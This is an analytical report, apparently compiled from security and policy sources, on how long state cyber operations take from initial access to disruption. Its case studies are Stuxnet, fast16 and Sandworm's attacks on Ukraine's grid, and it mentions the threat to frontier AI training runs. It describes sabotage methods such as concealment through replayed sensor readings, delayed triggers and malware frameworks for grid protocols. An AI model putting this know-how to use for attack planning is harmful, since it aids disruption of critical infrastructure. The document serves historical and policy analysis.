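# Lead times from initial network access to disruptive effect in state cyber operations

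## What a lead time is and how it is measured

The lead time of a cyber operation is the time it needs before it produces its effect. Governments have hacked power grids, factories, phone companies and satellite links in other countries to stop them working, and have usually spent weeks to years preparing. The question is whether a government that decides today to disrupt a chosen system abroad could do so within a few months. The answer matters to a leader who wants to cause a blackout during a crisis, and to anyone who wonders whether a rival could interrupt a frontier training run (the long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time) before it ended.

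*Six Myths About Offensive Cyber Operations* (Ramsey and Colletti, 2020), written by two members of the operations directorate of US Cyber Command, says that a cyberattack can itself last several hours and comes after weeks, months or years of gathering intelligence and building tools. It likens calling such attacks nearly instantaneous, as some writers on cyberwar have done, to judging the speed of an airstrike by the seconds between the bomb's release and its impact. The paper gives no timings for American operations, so this is testimony rather than measurement. American joint doctrine of December 2022 also warns that developing access to a target "can often take significant time", according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023), which quotes the document. The Pentagon restricts the doctrine itself to holders of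 its access cards.

### The stages of an operation

The most demanding operations target industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, turbines or centrifuges. *Webs of Deception* (Niskin, 2025) lists water treatment works, oil rigs, ship navigation and amusement park rides among the things these systems run. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a widely used description of how an attack on such a system unfolds, divides the attack into two halves.

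The first half resembles espionage. The attackers study the target from outside, get into a network and set up a reliable way to communicate with the machines inside it. They usually start on ordinary office computers, which are far from the machinery but hold a great deal of information about the plant. They then learn the network and work towards the system that can produce the effect, such as the server operators use to open and close circuit breakers. This half is much shorter for some victims because they connect control equipment directly to the internet or work with a supplier whose network is easier to enter.

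In the second half, the attackers build something that will have the chosen effect on that particular installation. They then test it, and a serious test needs the same or similar equipment, which they may have to buy. Assante and Lee warn of a "significant lag" between the two halves for this reason. They also expect attackers to do this work outside the victim's network, using stolen data, since only a brazen attacker would experiment on a running plant. The victim's records will therefore show almost nothing of it.

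Once the tool works, the attackers may act immediately or wait. Many states obtain pre-positioned access, a foothold in a network gained before there is any order to use it. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft detected Russian hackers seeking access to critical infrastructure "for future destruction", as *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) recounts. US Cyber Command likewise regards its presence on adversary networks as a way to achieve the effects it wants "in times of crisis or conflict", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Such a foothold can take months to years to gain and needs upkeep afterwards, according to Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace*.

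Destroying data requires much less than this. A wiper is software that destroys data or makes devices unusable, and it can be written without knowledge of industrial equipment such as turbines. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reports that one wiper, CaddyWiper, appeared in Ukrainian government offices, financial firms and other organisations from March 2022 onwards. It tries to erase any files it finds, whatever the victim's business. A state that only wants to disable office computers still has to get into the network, but it can reuse a tool it already has.

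### Four times, four answers

An operation has several stages, so there are several correct answers to how long it took. An invented case shows how much they can differ. On 1 March 2023 a military unit begins to study a neighbouring country's grid and the software that controls it. On 1 September 2023 it enters the grid company's office network. On 1 June 2024 it reaches the server that controls the breakers. Its tool is ready by 1 September 2024, but nothing more happens until 10 January 2025, when the president orders a blackout. The lights go out on 20 January. The four times below all end when the lights go out and differ only in where they start.

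| Time | Starts with | Length in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | the first work on the operation, including tools and research | about 22½ months |
| Access time | the first entry into the victim's network | about 16½ months |
| Final-stage time | reaching the system that can produce the effect | about 7½ months |
| Order time | the political or military order | 10 days |

One newspaper could truthfully report that this state needed ten days, and another that it needed nearly two years. The state could act within ten days of the order only because it already had access to the target and a finished tool. If the president had picked a target that nobody had looked at before, work would have started with the order, and order time would have equalled development time. For a government that decides today and has no foothold, development time is therefore a better guide than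 order time. Any general-purpose tools and skills its hackers already have would shorten it.

Published figures do not always distinguish between these times. *The Subversive Trilemma*, by the political scientist Maschmeyer, measures speed from the moment hackers start to develop an operation until it concludes, which is development time. It gives 19 months for the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015. But that count starts on 12 May 2014, when the hackers sent the deceptive emails that let them into the power companies, because the emails are the earliest datable event. The figure therefore leaves out any research they did before that day and is close to an access time. For the blackout of December 2016, the article counts 31 months from the same emails, which includes the whole of the earlier operation, and puts the additional work at twelve months. A reader who compares this 31 months with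 a figure of 6 months for another operation may be comparing two different intervals.

### What counts as a precise disruption

Speed matters only if the operation does what the attackers wanted. A disruption is precise if it makes the intended system fail in the intended way, at the intended time and for long enough to matter, without spreading significantly to other people's systems. A former military lawyer quoted by Breaking Defense said that it takes time to develop the access needed "to execute on the right targets at the right time".

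An operation can pass most of this and still fail. In March 2014 Ukraine unexpectedly called a presential election for 25 May. Hackers whom Maschmeyer links to Russian military intelligence, the GRU, got into the Central Election Commission's network soon afterwards and disabled its computers on 21 May, four days before the vote. But they had overlooked the commission's backups, and staff restored the system in time, after about twenty hours according to one Ukrainian expert and only "a few" according to another. The count was unaffected. Maschmeyer gives the preparation time as two months in his text and three in his table. Both figures fall within "a few months", so this is a useful early case of a state moving quickly against a chosen target with a fixed date and failing to achieve the effect.

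Judging the effect takes some guesswork, because attackers rarely publish their aims. Russia has neither acknowledged nor explained any of the five Ukrainian operations that Maschmeyer studied. The 2014 operation failed if its aim was to stop the count, but it did rather better if the aim was to give propagandists a story about a hacked election, since a group calling itself Cyber Berkut was boasting of the damage by 23 May. Maschmeyer avoids some of this guesswork by scoring control on what an outsider can observe: whether the victim discovered the operation early, whether it produced an effect, how fast the victim undid the effect, and how much collateral damage followed. The last three serve equally well as evidence of precision. Early discovery is a weaker sign, since victims sometimes notice an intruder and do nothing.

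Flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding is far quicker than any of this. An attacker who already controls enough hijacked computers can do it within hours of deciding to. During the Russian invasion of Georgia in 2008, researchers saw networks of hijacked computers being positioned and then activated shortly before the air strikes. The attacks affected over a third of Georgia's internet networks, and the country's National Bank suspended electronic services for 11 days, according to *Cyber Effects in Warfare*. Although these effects were serious and well timed, they don't show how long an attacker needs to get from initial access to disrupting a chosen system.

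The reason is that a flood never enters the target. It blocks a machine's public connection but leaves the machine and everything behind it unchanged. A flood can keep customers off a power company's website, but it cannot open the company's breakers. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* adopts the researcher Daniel Moore's distinction between event-based operations, which send something at a target for immediate effect, and presence-based operations, which begin with a lengthy intrusion and end with the damage. The same difference exists inside industrial networks, where Assante and Lee rate knocking a control system out of service as significantly easier than making the process behave in a designed way. Lead times matter for operations that need a presence, so the 2007 floods against Estonia do not prove that states can disrupt any target within hours.

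### How investigators date an intrusion

Investigators work backwards from the damage. They look for the earliest sign of the intruder in the logs (computers' records of logins and connections), the dates on files the intruder left behind, and the first appearance of a known hacking tool on a server. This evidence shows only that the intruder was there by a certain date, not when the intruder first got in.

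The first error is that the earliest surviving trace may be later than the real entry, so the true access time can be longer than the published one. The main cause is missing logs, which many organisations delete after 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an overview of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in network devices that store very little data. Once the logs had gone, investigators could not establish how those intruders got in. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted 14 days before someone noticed it, but the median for espionage was 122 days, longer than many organisations keep their logs. If the invented grid company above had kept logs for 90 days, investigators arriving on the night of the blackout could have seen back only to 22 October 2024. They might have reported an access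 time of three months instead of the true sixteen and a half.

Waiting causes the opposite error. Attackers who are ready may hold back until the moment suits them, so the time they took is longer than the time they needed. In the invented case, the unit spent seven and a half months in the final stage but worked for only the first three.

A real operation shows both errors. On 10 October 2022 Sandworm, a hacking group of the GRU, cut power from Ukrainian substations. Proska and colleagues, who investigated for Mandiant, found the group's first trace in June but never learned how it had got in, so they date the intrusion to "on, or prior to, June 2022". The access time was therefore at least a little over three months, with no known upper limit. One of the attackers' files bore a timestamp of 23 September. If the tool was finished that day, Sandworm took about two months from reaching the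 control system to having a working capability, then waited 17 days to use it. The outage coincided with the start of a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities, including the victim's, which would explain the delay, though the investigators say they lack the evidence to establish a link. The two-month estimate depends on that one timestamp. The intruders had also removed traces from the control system, and the file that probably held their commands to the substations was gone.

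The two errors affect different inferences, so they do not cancel out. Traces of earlier access may have been lost, so a short access time is unreliable proof that a state moved fast. A long access time may include waiting, which makes it unreliable proof that the state could not have moved faster. Waiting is the harder problem when estimating what a hurried state could do, because investigators can sometimes show when a tool was ready but can seldom show that its owners were working as fast as they could until then.

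### Who publishes the evidence, and what is missing

Most evidence about access time and final-stage time comes from victims' machines, through national response teams and the security firms that victims hire. Those machines hold little evidence about development time, so researchers rely on dates inside the attackers' tools or on leaks. Order time leaves no trace on a victim's computer and becomes known, if ever, through leaked papers, an indictment or officials who talk to journalists. Indictments have been more useful for establishing who carried out an operation than when it was ordered. Charges have tied Sandworm to a particular GRU unit, but American and other prosecutors rarely see inside the command that gave the order.

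The number of publications about an operation is a poor guide to how well its lead time has been measured. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), an American national laboratory's study of the April 2022 attempt to black out part of Ukraine, relies on publicly available information, so where it agrees with the original investigators on a date, it does not provide a second measurement. The original evidence can also be thin. Assante and Lee complain that operators of industrial systems have had little visibility into their own networks and little forensic data to offer after a break-in.

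Failed operations are the largest gap in the evidence. Ramsey and Colletti point out that a changed password or a software update can undo months of work, and an operation that fails this way causes no outage to investigate. A few failures become public, like the one in April 2022, but nobody knows how many hurried attempts failed. Even a well-documented fast success would show only that a fast operation can work, not how often one does.

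Other operations stay hidden for decades. In April 2026, researchers at the security firm SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage tool containing a component with a file date of 19 July 2005. SecurityWeek reported that the tool altered engineering and physics software so that calculations came out slightly wrong, which could slow a research programme or weaken what engineers built with the results. The name had been public since 2017 in a list of software that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from hackers widely associated with the US National Security Agency (The Hacker News, 2026). This connection suggests, but does not prove, an American origin. The file date does not show when anyone entered a network with the tool, so the lead time for fast16 is still unknown.

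That record includes few Western operations. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff named Cyber Command among the "first movers" but gave no details, and the Pentagon's stated policy is that the command does not discuss its plans, operations or effects. Much of the detailed evidence concerns Russia's attacks on Ukraine, where conditions favoured the attacker. Maschmeyer notes that the two languages are close, that Russia had spies inside Ukrainian institutions and that Ukrainian plants used Russian technology. A state attacking a less familiar country should expect to need longer than Russia did.

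## Olympic Games and Stuxnet

The United States and Israel used Stuxnet, a computer worm that copied itself from machine to machine, against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges, connected in groups of 164 called cascades, spun very fast to separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier. Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran this equipment and drove the centrifuges in ways that could break them. The wider operation was reportedly code-named Olympic Games, and neither government has acknowledged it.

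Accounts of how Stuxnet was planned and delivered come from journalists citing anonymous sources. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *Revealed*, reported that an agent of the Dutch intelligence service helped to plan and carry out the attack. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, 2026) adds dates for 2006 and 2007. Zero Day is Zetter's newsletter, so the article does not independently confirm the earlier report.

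The forensic evidence comes from copies of the worm. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the security firm Symantec, analyzes the 2009 and 2010 versions. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) describes an older version that the firm found later. Evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) compares those counts with what the code could do.

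| Date | Step | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The CIA and Israel's Mossad ask the Dutch service for help | Zetter and Modderkolk | Journalism |
| 3 November 2005 | The attackers register a server for communicating with the worm | McDonald and colleagues | Forensic |
| Early 2006 | A sabotage test succeeds in the United States, and President Bush authorises the operation | Zero Day | Journalism |
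| May 2006 | The developers update the code | Zero Day | Journalism |
| Autumn 2007 | The Dutch agent installs the worm on machines in Iran | Zero Day | Journalism |
| 15 November 2007 | Someone submits Stuxnet 0.5 to a public scanning service | McDonald and colleagues | Forensic |
| 22 June 2009 | The developers finish a new version, which infects an Iranian company 12 hours later | Symantec | Forensic |
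| November 2009 to late January 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges break | Albright and colleagues | Inference from inspectors' counts |
| 1 March and 14 April 2010 | The developers finish two further versions | Symantec | Forensic |
| 17 June 2010 | The security firm VirusBlokAda reports the worm | Symantec | Public record |

The two kinds of evidence agree well for 2007. A copy of Stuxnet 0.5 was in circulation by mid-November, which fits the report that an agent planted the worm that autumn. But its presence on a scanning service does not establish that anyone carried it into Natanz, or who did. The start of the work is harder to date because most of the timestamps inside Stuxnet 0.5 point to 2001, and McDonald and colleagues consider them unreliable. The server registration is therefore the earliest usable forensic date.

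Accounts also differ on when the Dutch recruited their agent, an Iranian engineer. One summary of Zetter and Modderkolk's report says the Dutch service had already recruited him when the request came in 2004. The Times of Israel, summarising the same report, says the Dutch recruited him because the Americans and Israelis asked. If he was already working for the Dutch, a lead time counted from 2004 leaves out the time they had already spent cultivating him.

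Stuxnet 0.5 closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, one of the plant's large units, so that pressure would build up in the centrifuges. It is unclear whether this broke any centrifuges. The 2009 version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead, used a different software framework and had more ways to spread. McDonald and colleagues take the redesign as a sign that the first attack had not fully achieved its purpose.

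### What took the time

The attackers first needed to know how the plant was laid out, because engineers configure each industrial controller for a particular installation, and a program that sabotages one plant may do nothing in another. Stuxnet 0.5 contained a detailed description of its target. It checked for equipment labels naming modules A21 to A28, a range that includes the publicly known module names at Natanz, and for cascades arranged in 15 stages, with a specified number of centrifuges in each stage.

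Iran never let IAEA inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify its exact type, and the agency did not know which devices set the speed of the motors. Albright and colleagues conclude that if Natanz was the target, the worm's developers used information that the IAEA lacked. The Dutch agent is one possible source. According to Zetter and Modderkolk, he got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company and supplied data used to develop the worm.

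Symantec reasoned that the developers must then have built a copy of the control system for testing, with the same controllers and attached equipment. It estimated that the full cycle might have taken six months and five to ten core developers, besides testers and managers. The firm called this scenario speculation, and it wrote two years before publishing its analysis of Stuxnet 0.5, so the estimate leaves out that earlier weapon. Six months is plausible for a team that already has the plant's design documents, but it is a poor guide to the length of the whole operation, because the successful test shown to Bush came roughly a year and a half before the reported delivery.

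Natanz's control systems had no internet connection, which caused a further delay. The attackers could not steer the worm once it was inside, so they had to build every instruction for the sabotage into it beforehand. Stuxnet 0.5 spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program the controllers, so someone had to carry an infected file in or share it with a colleague. Later versions could also spread through ordinary office networks and USB sticks. Even so, Albright and colleagues thought that a worm released in early or mid-2009 could have taken months to get from an infected personal computer to the controllers.

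The attackers also wanted the damage to look like ordinary failure. Iran's centrifuges broke often, at a rate of up to ten percent a year according to officials close to the IAEA. A few more breakages would attract little notice if they came slowly and the operators' screens looked normal. Both attacks therefore began with a long wait and replayed recorded readings to the operators during the sabotage. Stuxnet 0.5 could wait about 30 days for the cascades to reach steady operation.

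A counter in the code of the 2009 version set the wait before each attack. It started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104 before an attack could begin. It rose by one for each suitable reading from the motors, up to 60 a minute, so the first wait lasted at least 18,533 minutes, or almost 13 days. The code then raised the motors' speed for 15 minutes and restored normal operation. The counter restarted from zero, so the next wait lasted nearly 27 days, after which the code slowed the motors for 50 minutes. These waits lengthened the final stage only because the attackers wanted to keep the sabotage hidden.

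Iran's construction schedule may account for some of the remaining years. In late 2007 Iran was still setting up and operating its first module of about 2,952 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Module A26, which later suffered the heaviest losses, was under construction by early 2008. A weapon finished in 2006 could have damaged far fewer centrifuges. The long development time is therefore weaker evidence of how fast the Americans and Israelis could have worked, because they had no reason to finish before the target existed.

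### Five years or five months

The four times differ by years for Stuxnet. All the figures below except the last end with the breakages of November 2009 to January 2010, on the assumption that Stuxnet caused them. The last figure ends with the first attack on the motors.

| Starting point | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the Dutch service, 2004 | about five to six years | Development time |
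| Registration of the server, November 2005 | a little over four years | Development time from the first forensic date |
| Bush's authorisation, early 2006 | nearly four years | Order time |
| The agent's reported delivery, autumn 2007 | two years or slightly more | Access time |
| First infection by the 2009 version, 23 June 2009 | about five to seven months | Access time for the new version, counted from a supplier's network |
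| Arrival of the 2009 version at a controller, date unknown | at least 13 days | Final-stage time |

Symantec could trace the later versions of Stuxnet back to their first victims, five organisations in Iran, because each copy of the worm kept a list of the computers it had passed through. The time between finishing a version and infecting one of these organisations ranged from 12 hours to 28 days, with a median of 26 days, although a wrongly set computer clock could distort any of these figures.

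None of those infections was at Natanz. Kaspersky's later analysis, *Stuxnet* (2014), identified four of the five victims as Iranian industrial automation companies. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which had developed and tested Iran's centrifuges, though it could have been another company with a similar name. The attackers presumably hoped that the worm would spread from such companies to the plant. So the 12 hours measure how long a team that already had a weapon took to deliver it to a supplier. Kaspersky considers the interval too short for someone to have carried the file on a USB stick. The attackers infected the same computer again in April 2010, which suggests that they had a reusable way in, and nobody knows how long they had spent obtaining it.

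It is not known when the 2009 version reached the plant. If the worm caused breakages that ended by late January 2010, it must have arrived by about the middle of that month, just under seven months after the developers finished it, because its code needed almost 13 days at a controller before it could act. It may have arrived much sooner. In June 2009 module A26 had 12 cascades enriching uranium; by August it had ten, and by November six. Albright and colleagues attribute the decline to "some type of problem" without naming Stuxnet as the cause. If the worm caused the August drop, the new version took effect about two months after it was finished.

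Five to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how quickly the United States and Israel could attack Natanz again in a new way, after years of studying the plant. A government choosing an equally difficult target today, with no agent inside and no test equipment, would be in the position they were in around 2004. Judging by their experience, it would have no reason to expect results within a year.

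### How much damage, and how much delay

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 that Iran had installed at the peak in November 2009. Nobody outside Iran saw them break, but in February 2010 the inspectors reported that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in A26. Those 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues inferred that about 1,000 had failed and needed replacing. At ten percent a year, the highest normal failure rate, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose fewer than 200 in the ten or eleven weeks in question, so ordinary breakage is unlikely to explain all the losses.

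The evidence linking Stuxnet to Iran's centrifuge problems is circumstantial but fairly strong. After one of its attacks, the code returned the motors to 1,064 hertz (turns per second). An official from a government that tracked Iran's programme had independently given the same figure as the centrifuge's normal frequency. The highest speed the code set, 1,410 hertz, is close to the point at which the spinning tube would fly apart. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic agency said the virus had arrived "one year and several months ago", which fits the summer of 2009, but denied that it had harmed equipment.

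Albright and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that the worm looked for. The failures in A26 might have come from a batch of badly made centrifuges, although that would not explain why the centrifuges ran for so long first. The attack on the motors may also have ended before they reached the most destructive speed. In a later report, their employer, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), nevertheless kept the estimate of about 1,000 centrifuges and added that Iran had turned off many more.

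The length of the delay Stuxnet caused is more disputed than the number of centrifuges it broke. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while centrifuges were breaking, apparently because the remaining cascades worked better. Daily Alert, summarizing reporting on the inspectors' files, describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the lost ones. By February 2011 the institute's view was that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium, as Iran Times quotes it. The same report said that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, which would make each loss more serious.

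Other researchers rate Stuxnet's effect lower. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed and may even have benefited Iran overall. According to the Cato Institute, the political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks Stuxnet at best slowed the rate of enrichment temporarily. The institute also points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. That growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but estimating the delay would require knowing how much more uranium Iran would have had without the attack.

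Whether the operation succeeded depends on what its planners wanted. If they meant to destroy every centrifuge at Natanz, they failed. Zero Day describes a more modest aim of causing small losses over a long period, with no visible cause, to slow enrichment and buy time for negotiations. Breaking a thousand centrifuges would partly achieve that.

### The escape

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and had seen connections from more than 155 countries. The sabotage code acted only when it found a particular arrangement of controllers and motors, so the worm did not wreck machinery across the world. The operation as a whole was still not a precise disruption, because the worm infected a very large number of other people's computers and their owners had to remove it.

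The March 2010 version of Stuxnet accounted for 69 percent of the roughly 12,000 infections that Symantec traced to the five original organisations. It infected the automation company Behpajooh on 23 March and reached Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, on 24 April. From there it spread through thousands of computers, and by July it was in Russian and Belarusian companies. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had lost control of the worm.

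All of this happened after the centrifuges had broken. The 2009 version, the likely cause of those losses, had fewer ways of spreading and left few known infections, though Symantec warns that researchers recovered few samples from that period. The 2009 attack, which has the best evidence of an effect, may therefore have been reasonably well contained. The effect of the 2010 versions is less certain. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) raised the possibility that Stuxnet caused an unexplained halt to enrichment that inspectors reported in November 2010, when the worm was already public.

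Adding more ways for Stuxnet to spread gave the attackers a better chance of crossing into a network they could not reach directly, but less control over where else the worm went. This broadly fits Maschmeyer's subversive trilemma, his thesis that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another. The spread also ended the operation's secrecy. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet had gone undetected for three years when it began crashing computers outside Natanz and investigators found it.

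### Fast16

The sabotage tool fast16 dates from the same period. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis, dates the program that carries the damaging component to 30 August 2005. That is six weeks after the component itself and about two months before the attackers registered Stuxnet's server. SentinelOne places fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but this is true only if Stuxnet is dated from when it became public. Zero Day treats the two as contemporaries, and possibly as parts of one campaign against Iran.

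Fast16 altered the engineering programs as the computer loaded them, so they gave wrong results without showing an error. An engineer could have caught this by repeating the calculation on a clean computer. To make that less likely, the tool copied itself to other machines on the same network, where the calculation would go wrong in the same way. It first checked that each machine was on the local network, so it was much less likely than the later Stuxnet to spread around the world.

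Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of the affected programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The tool interfered only when someone simulated detonating high explosives and the material became denser than uranium can get outside an imploding bomb. It then lowered results such as pressure. Engineers might have concluded that a sound design had failed and spent months correcting a fault that did not exist. Albright, who thinks Iran was the target, told Zero Day that the tool could have been "very disruptive", but Symantec says that the users' reaction is unknown and that an expert might have noticed values that did not fit together.

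Fast16 contained separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added instructions for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers, puzzled by their results, had gone back to the older version and the attackers added support for it in response. If so, the operation lasted for years, and the attackers needed up-to-date intelligence on what software was installed on the target's computers.

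Fast16 is the closest known precedent for sabotaging a long computation such as a training run, but its access time is unknown. Someone uploaded the only known copy to a public scanning service in October 2017. Albright cannot rule out North Korea or Syria as the target.

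## The attacks on Ukraine's power grid, 2015, 2016 and 2022

Sandworm has tried to black out parts of Ukraine at least four times. It cut power on 23 December 2015 and 17 December 2016, failed in April 2022, and probably cut power again on 10 October 2022. Because the attacker, the country and the type of target stayed the same, comparing these attacks helps show what work a state must repeat for each new attack and what it can reuse.

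The evidence that one group was responsible grew over the years. Booz Allen's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) states that nothing irrefutably connected the first blackout to a particular attacker. In 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 over the first two blackouts and several other attacks (US Department of Justice, *Indictment*, 2020). Proska and colleagues at first tracked the October 2022 intruders under a separate label but later concluded they were Sandworm. The people involved may have changed between attacks. Slowik's *Anatomy of an attack* (2018) calls the team behind the 2016 blackout Electrum and suggests that it had previously built industrial tools for Sandworm.

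### December 2015: breakers opened by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers from the control screens. They struck all three within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), an investigation by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute. Maschmeyer puts the number at 230,000. Staff restored power within about six hours by switching to manual control.

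The hackers opened the breakers using the power companies' own software rather than malware. They had used a malicious program called BlackEnergy 3 to get into the companies' office networks and steal passwords, which let them log in to the control networks as if they were employees. They also used a wiper, KillDisk, to disable computers and slow the recovery.

With this method, the attackers did not have to write a program that could operate a power grid, but they had to learn to operate one themselves. Each of the three companies used a different system to manage its network. E-ISAC and SANS concluded that the attackers must have studied all three systems and picked out targets in each.

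The attackers also took steps to prolong the blackout. They wrote malicious firmware for the devices that pass commands from the control room to the substations, to stop operators from closing the breakers remotely. At one or more companies, they arranged for the backup power supply to fail, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC and SANS were highly confident that the attackers had tested their tools before the attack, probably on their own equipment. They considered the group's patience in studying its victims to be its greatest strength, ahead of its tools and expertise.

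The attackers could look up what equipment the companies had installed because suppliers had published the details online. The remote connections into the control networks apparently required only a password, and nobody seems to have been watching those networks for intruders. Maschmeyer writes that all the affected companies nevertheless discovered the break-in months before the blackout and did nothing about it. If one of them had acted, the attackers might have lost months of work.

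The attackers probably had other targets at the same time. Booz Allen lists eleven related attacks between May 2014 and January 2016, on targets including railways, television stations, a mining company and regional governments. On 24 and 25 October 2015, for example, hackers destroyed video files and equipment at several broadcasters during Ukrainian elections. If the same people ran these operations, they were working on other attacks for some of the time they were inside the power companies' networks.

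Nobody has established whether or when Russia's leaders ordered the blackout. One theory is that it was retaliation for sabotage on 21 and 22 November 2015, when unidentified attackers damaged pylons carrying electricity to Crimea, which Russia had annexed. Booz Allen considers this possible, and Maschmeyer finds no conclusive evidence for it. If the theory is right, the time from order to blackout was about a month, but only because the hackers had been in the networks for at least five months before the sabotage.

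The 2015 attack came close to a precise disruption. The hackers produced the effect they had prepared at three chosen companies, almost simultaneously, and it did not spread to anyone else. But the attack achieved little. By Maschmeyer's figures, it affected less than one percent of Ukraine's population and interrupted about 0.015 percent of the country's daily electricity consumption. The companies were affected for longer than their customers because they had to keep running their networks under constraints after power returned.

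### Nineteen months or seven

Maschmeyer counts 19 months from Sandworm's first deceptive emails, sent on 12 May 2014, to the blackout. Sandworm needed about five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. E-ISAC and SANS describe a much shorter operation. They think the attackers got in more than six months before the blackout, and their chart of the attack begins in March 2015. According to the American indictment, preparations began in late spring 2015 with emails that gave the attackers access to all three companies. That would make the lead time about seven months.

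Booz Allen's chronology explains most of the difference. On 12 May 2014 the attackers targeted only one of the three companies that later lost power. The same day they emailed all six of Ukraine's state railway operators, and Maschmeyer notes that even the emails to energy staff were about the railways. In late March 2015 they sent a new wave of emails to electricity companies in western Ukraine. Booz Allen could not tell when the malware infection began, so it gives a range from May 2014 to June 2015.

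Seven to nine months is the better estimate of how long the attackers had access before the blackout. It counts from when investigators think they had a working foothold. Maschmeyer counts from an earlier email about railways sent to a power company, but that company may have been one of many recipients in a broad search for access, and the attackers may not yet have been planning a blackout. If they gained a foothold in 2014 that was never discovered, the true figure could be 19 months.

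The split into five and fourteen months has less support than the total. The five months end in October 2014, when the security firm iSight reported that Sandworm was using a previously unknown Windows flaw against energy providers. Other researchers then found that the group had also identified a flaw in software for supervising industrial equipment. These reports are good evidence of Sandworm's interests, but they do not show that it was inside the three companies' control systems. Booz Allen dates the work in those systems to between June and December 2015. On that dating, the final-stage time was six months at most, so fourteen months is not a reliable estimate of how long it takes to learn to operate a power grid.

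### December 2016: Industroyer

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation near Kyiv lost 202.9 megawatts of supply. Ukrenergo, which owned the substation and runs Ukraine's high-voltage transmission network, restored power within 75 minutes by switching to manual control, as it had learned to do from the previous year's attack.

This time the commands were sent by malware, which security firms named Industroyer or CrashOverride. It was the first publicly known malware designed to disrupt a power grid. It consisted of a launcher with a timer, modules for four standard protocols for communicating with grid equipment, and a wiper that ran two hours later. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, published by Dragos, the industrial security firm where Slowik then worked, says the developers built the malware as a framework that could also be used against grids in other countries. Slowik adds that it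 works only with a module that matches the victim's equipment. Two of the four modules used protocols that North American grids generally do not.

Slowik later obtained logs from the victim, which allow unusually exact dating of the last weeks.

| Date in 2016 | What the attackers did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Possibly sent the emails that first let them in | Slowik |
| April | Had compromised the company's network | US Department of Justice |
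| October at the latest | Were established in the office network | Slowik |
| 1 December | Created accounts on a machine connected to the control network | Slowik |
| 12 December | Began testing access to more than 100 machines | Slowik |
| About 16 December | Started copying Industroyer to the machines they had chosen | Slowik |
| 17 December | Cut the power | Slowik |

The indictment therefore gives an access time of about eight months for this victim specifically. It includes no evidence for the April date, and the logs alone support only about seven weeks. The access time could be as long as eleven months, since Slowik gives January 2016 as the earliest possible date. He may have had in mind the emails Booz Allen describes, which were sent to around 100 organisations on 19 and 20 January and forged to look as though they came from Ukrenergo, but he does not say so.

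The final stage took at most 16 days from the first known entry into the control network. It was probably shorter, since the attackers seem to have reached the machines that could command the breakers only after 12 December. This is very fast for a grid attack, but the attackers had done much of the work beforehand. They arrived with a finished program and needed only to find the right machines and give the program its targets, so the 16 days do not include the time spent building it. Slowik also infers from their use of machine names on 12 December that they had already mapped the network, although the logs that would confirm this are missing.

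### The part that failed

The attackers had wanted to do more than cause an hour-long blackout. They also had a tool meant to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect grid equipment before a fault can damage it. The tool, which Slowik calls "effectively useless", sent its traffic to the wrong places because a programming mistake reversed the relays' network addresses. The addresses were also fixed inside the program, so the attackers could not correct them that night.

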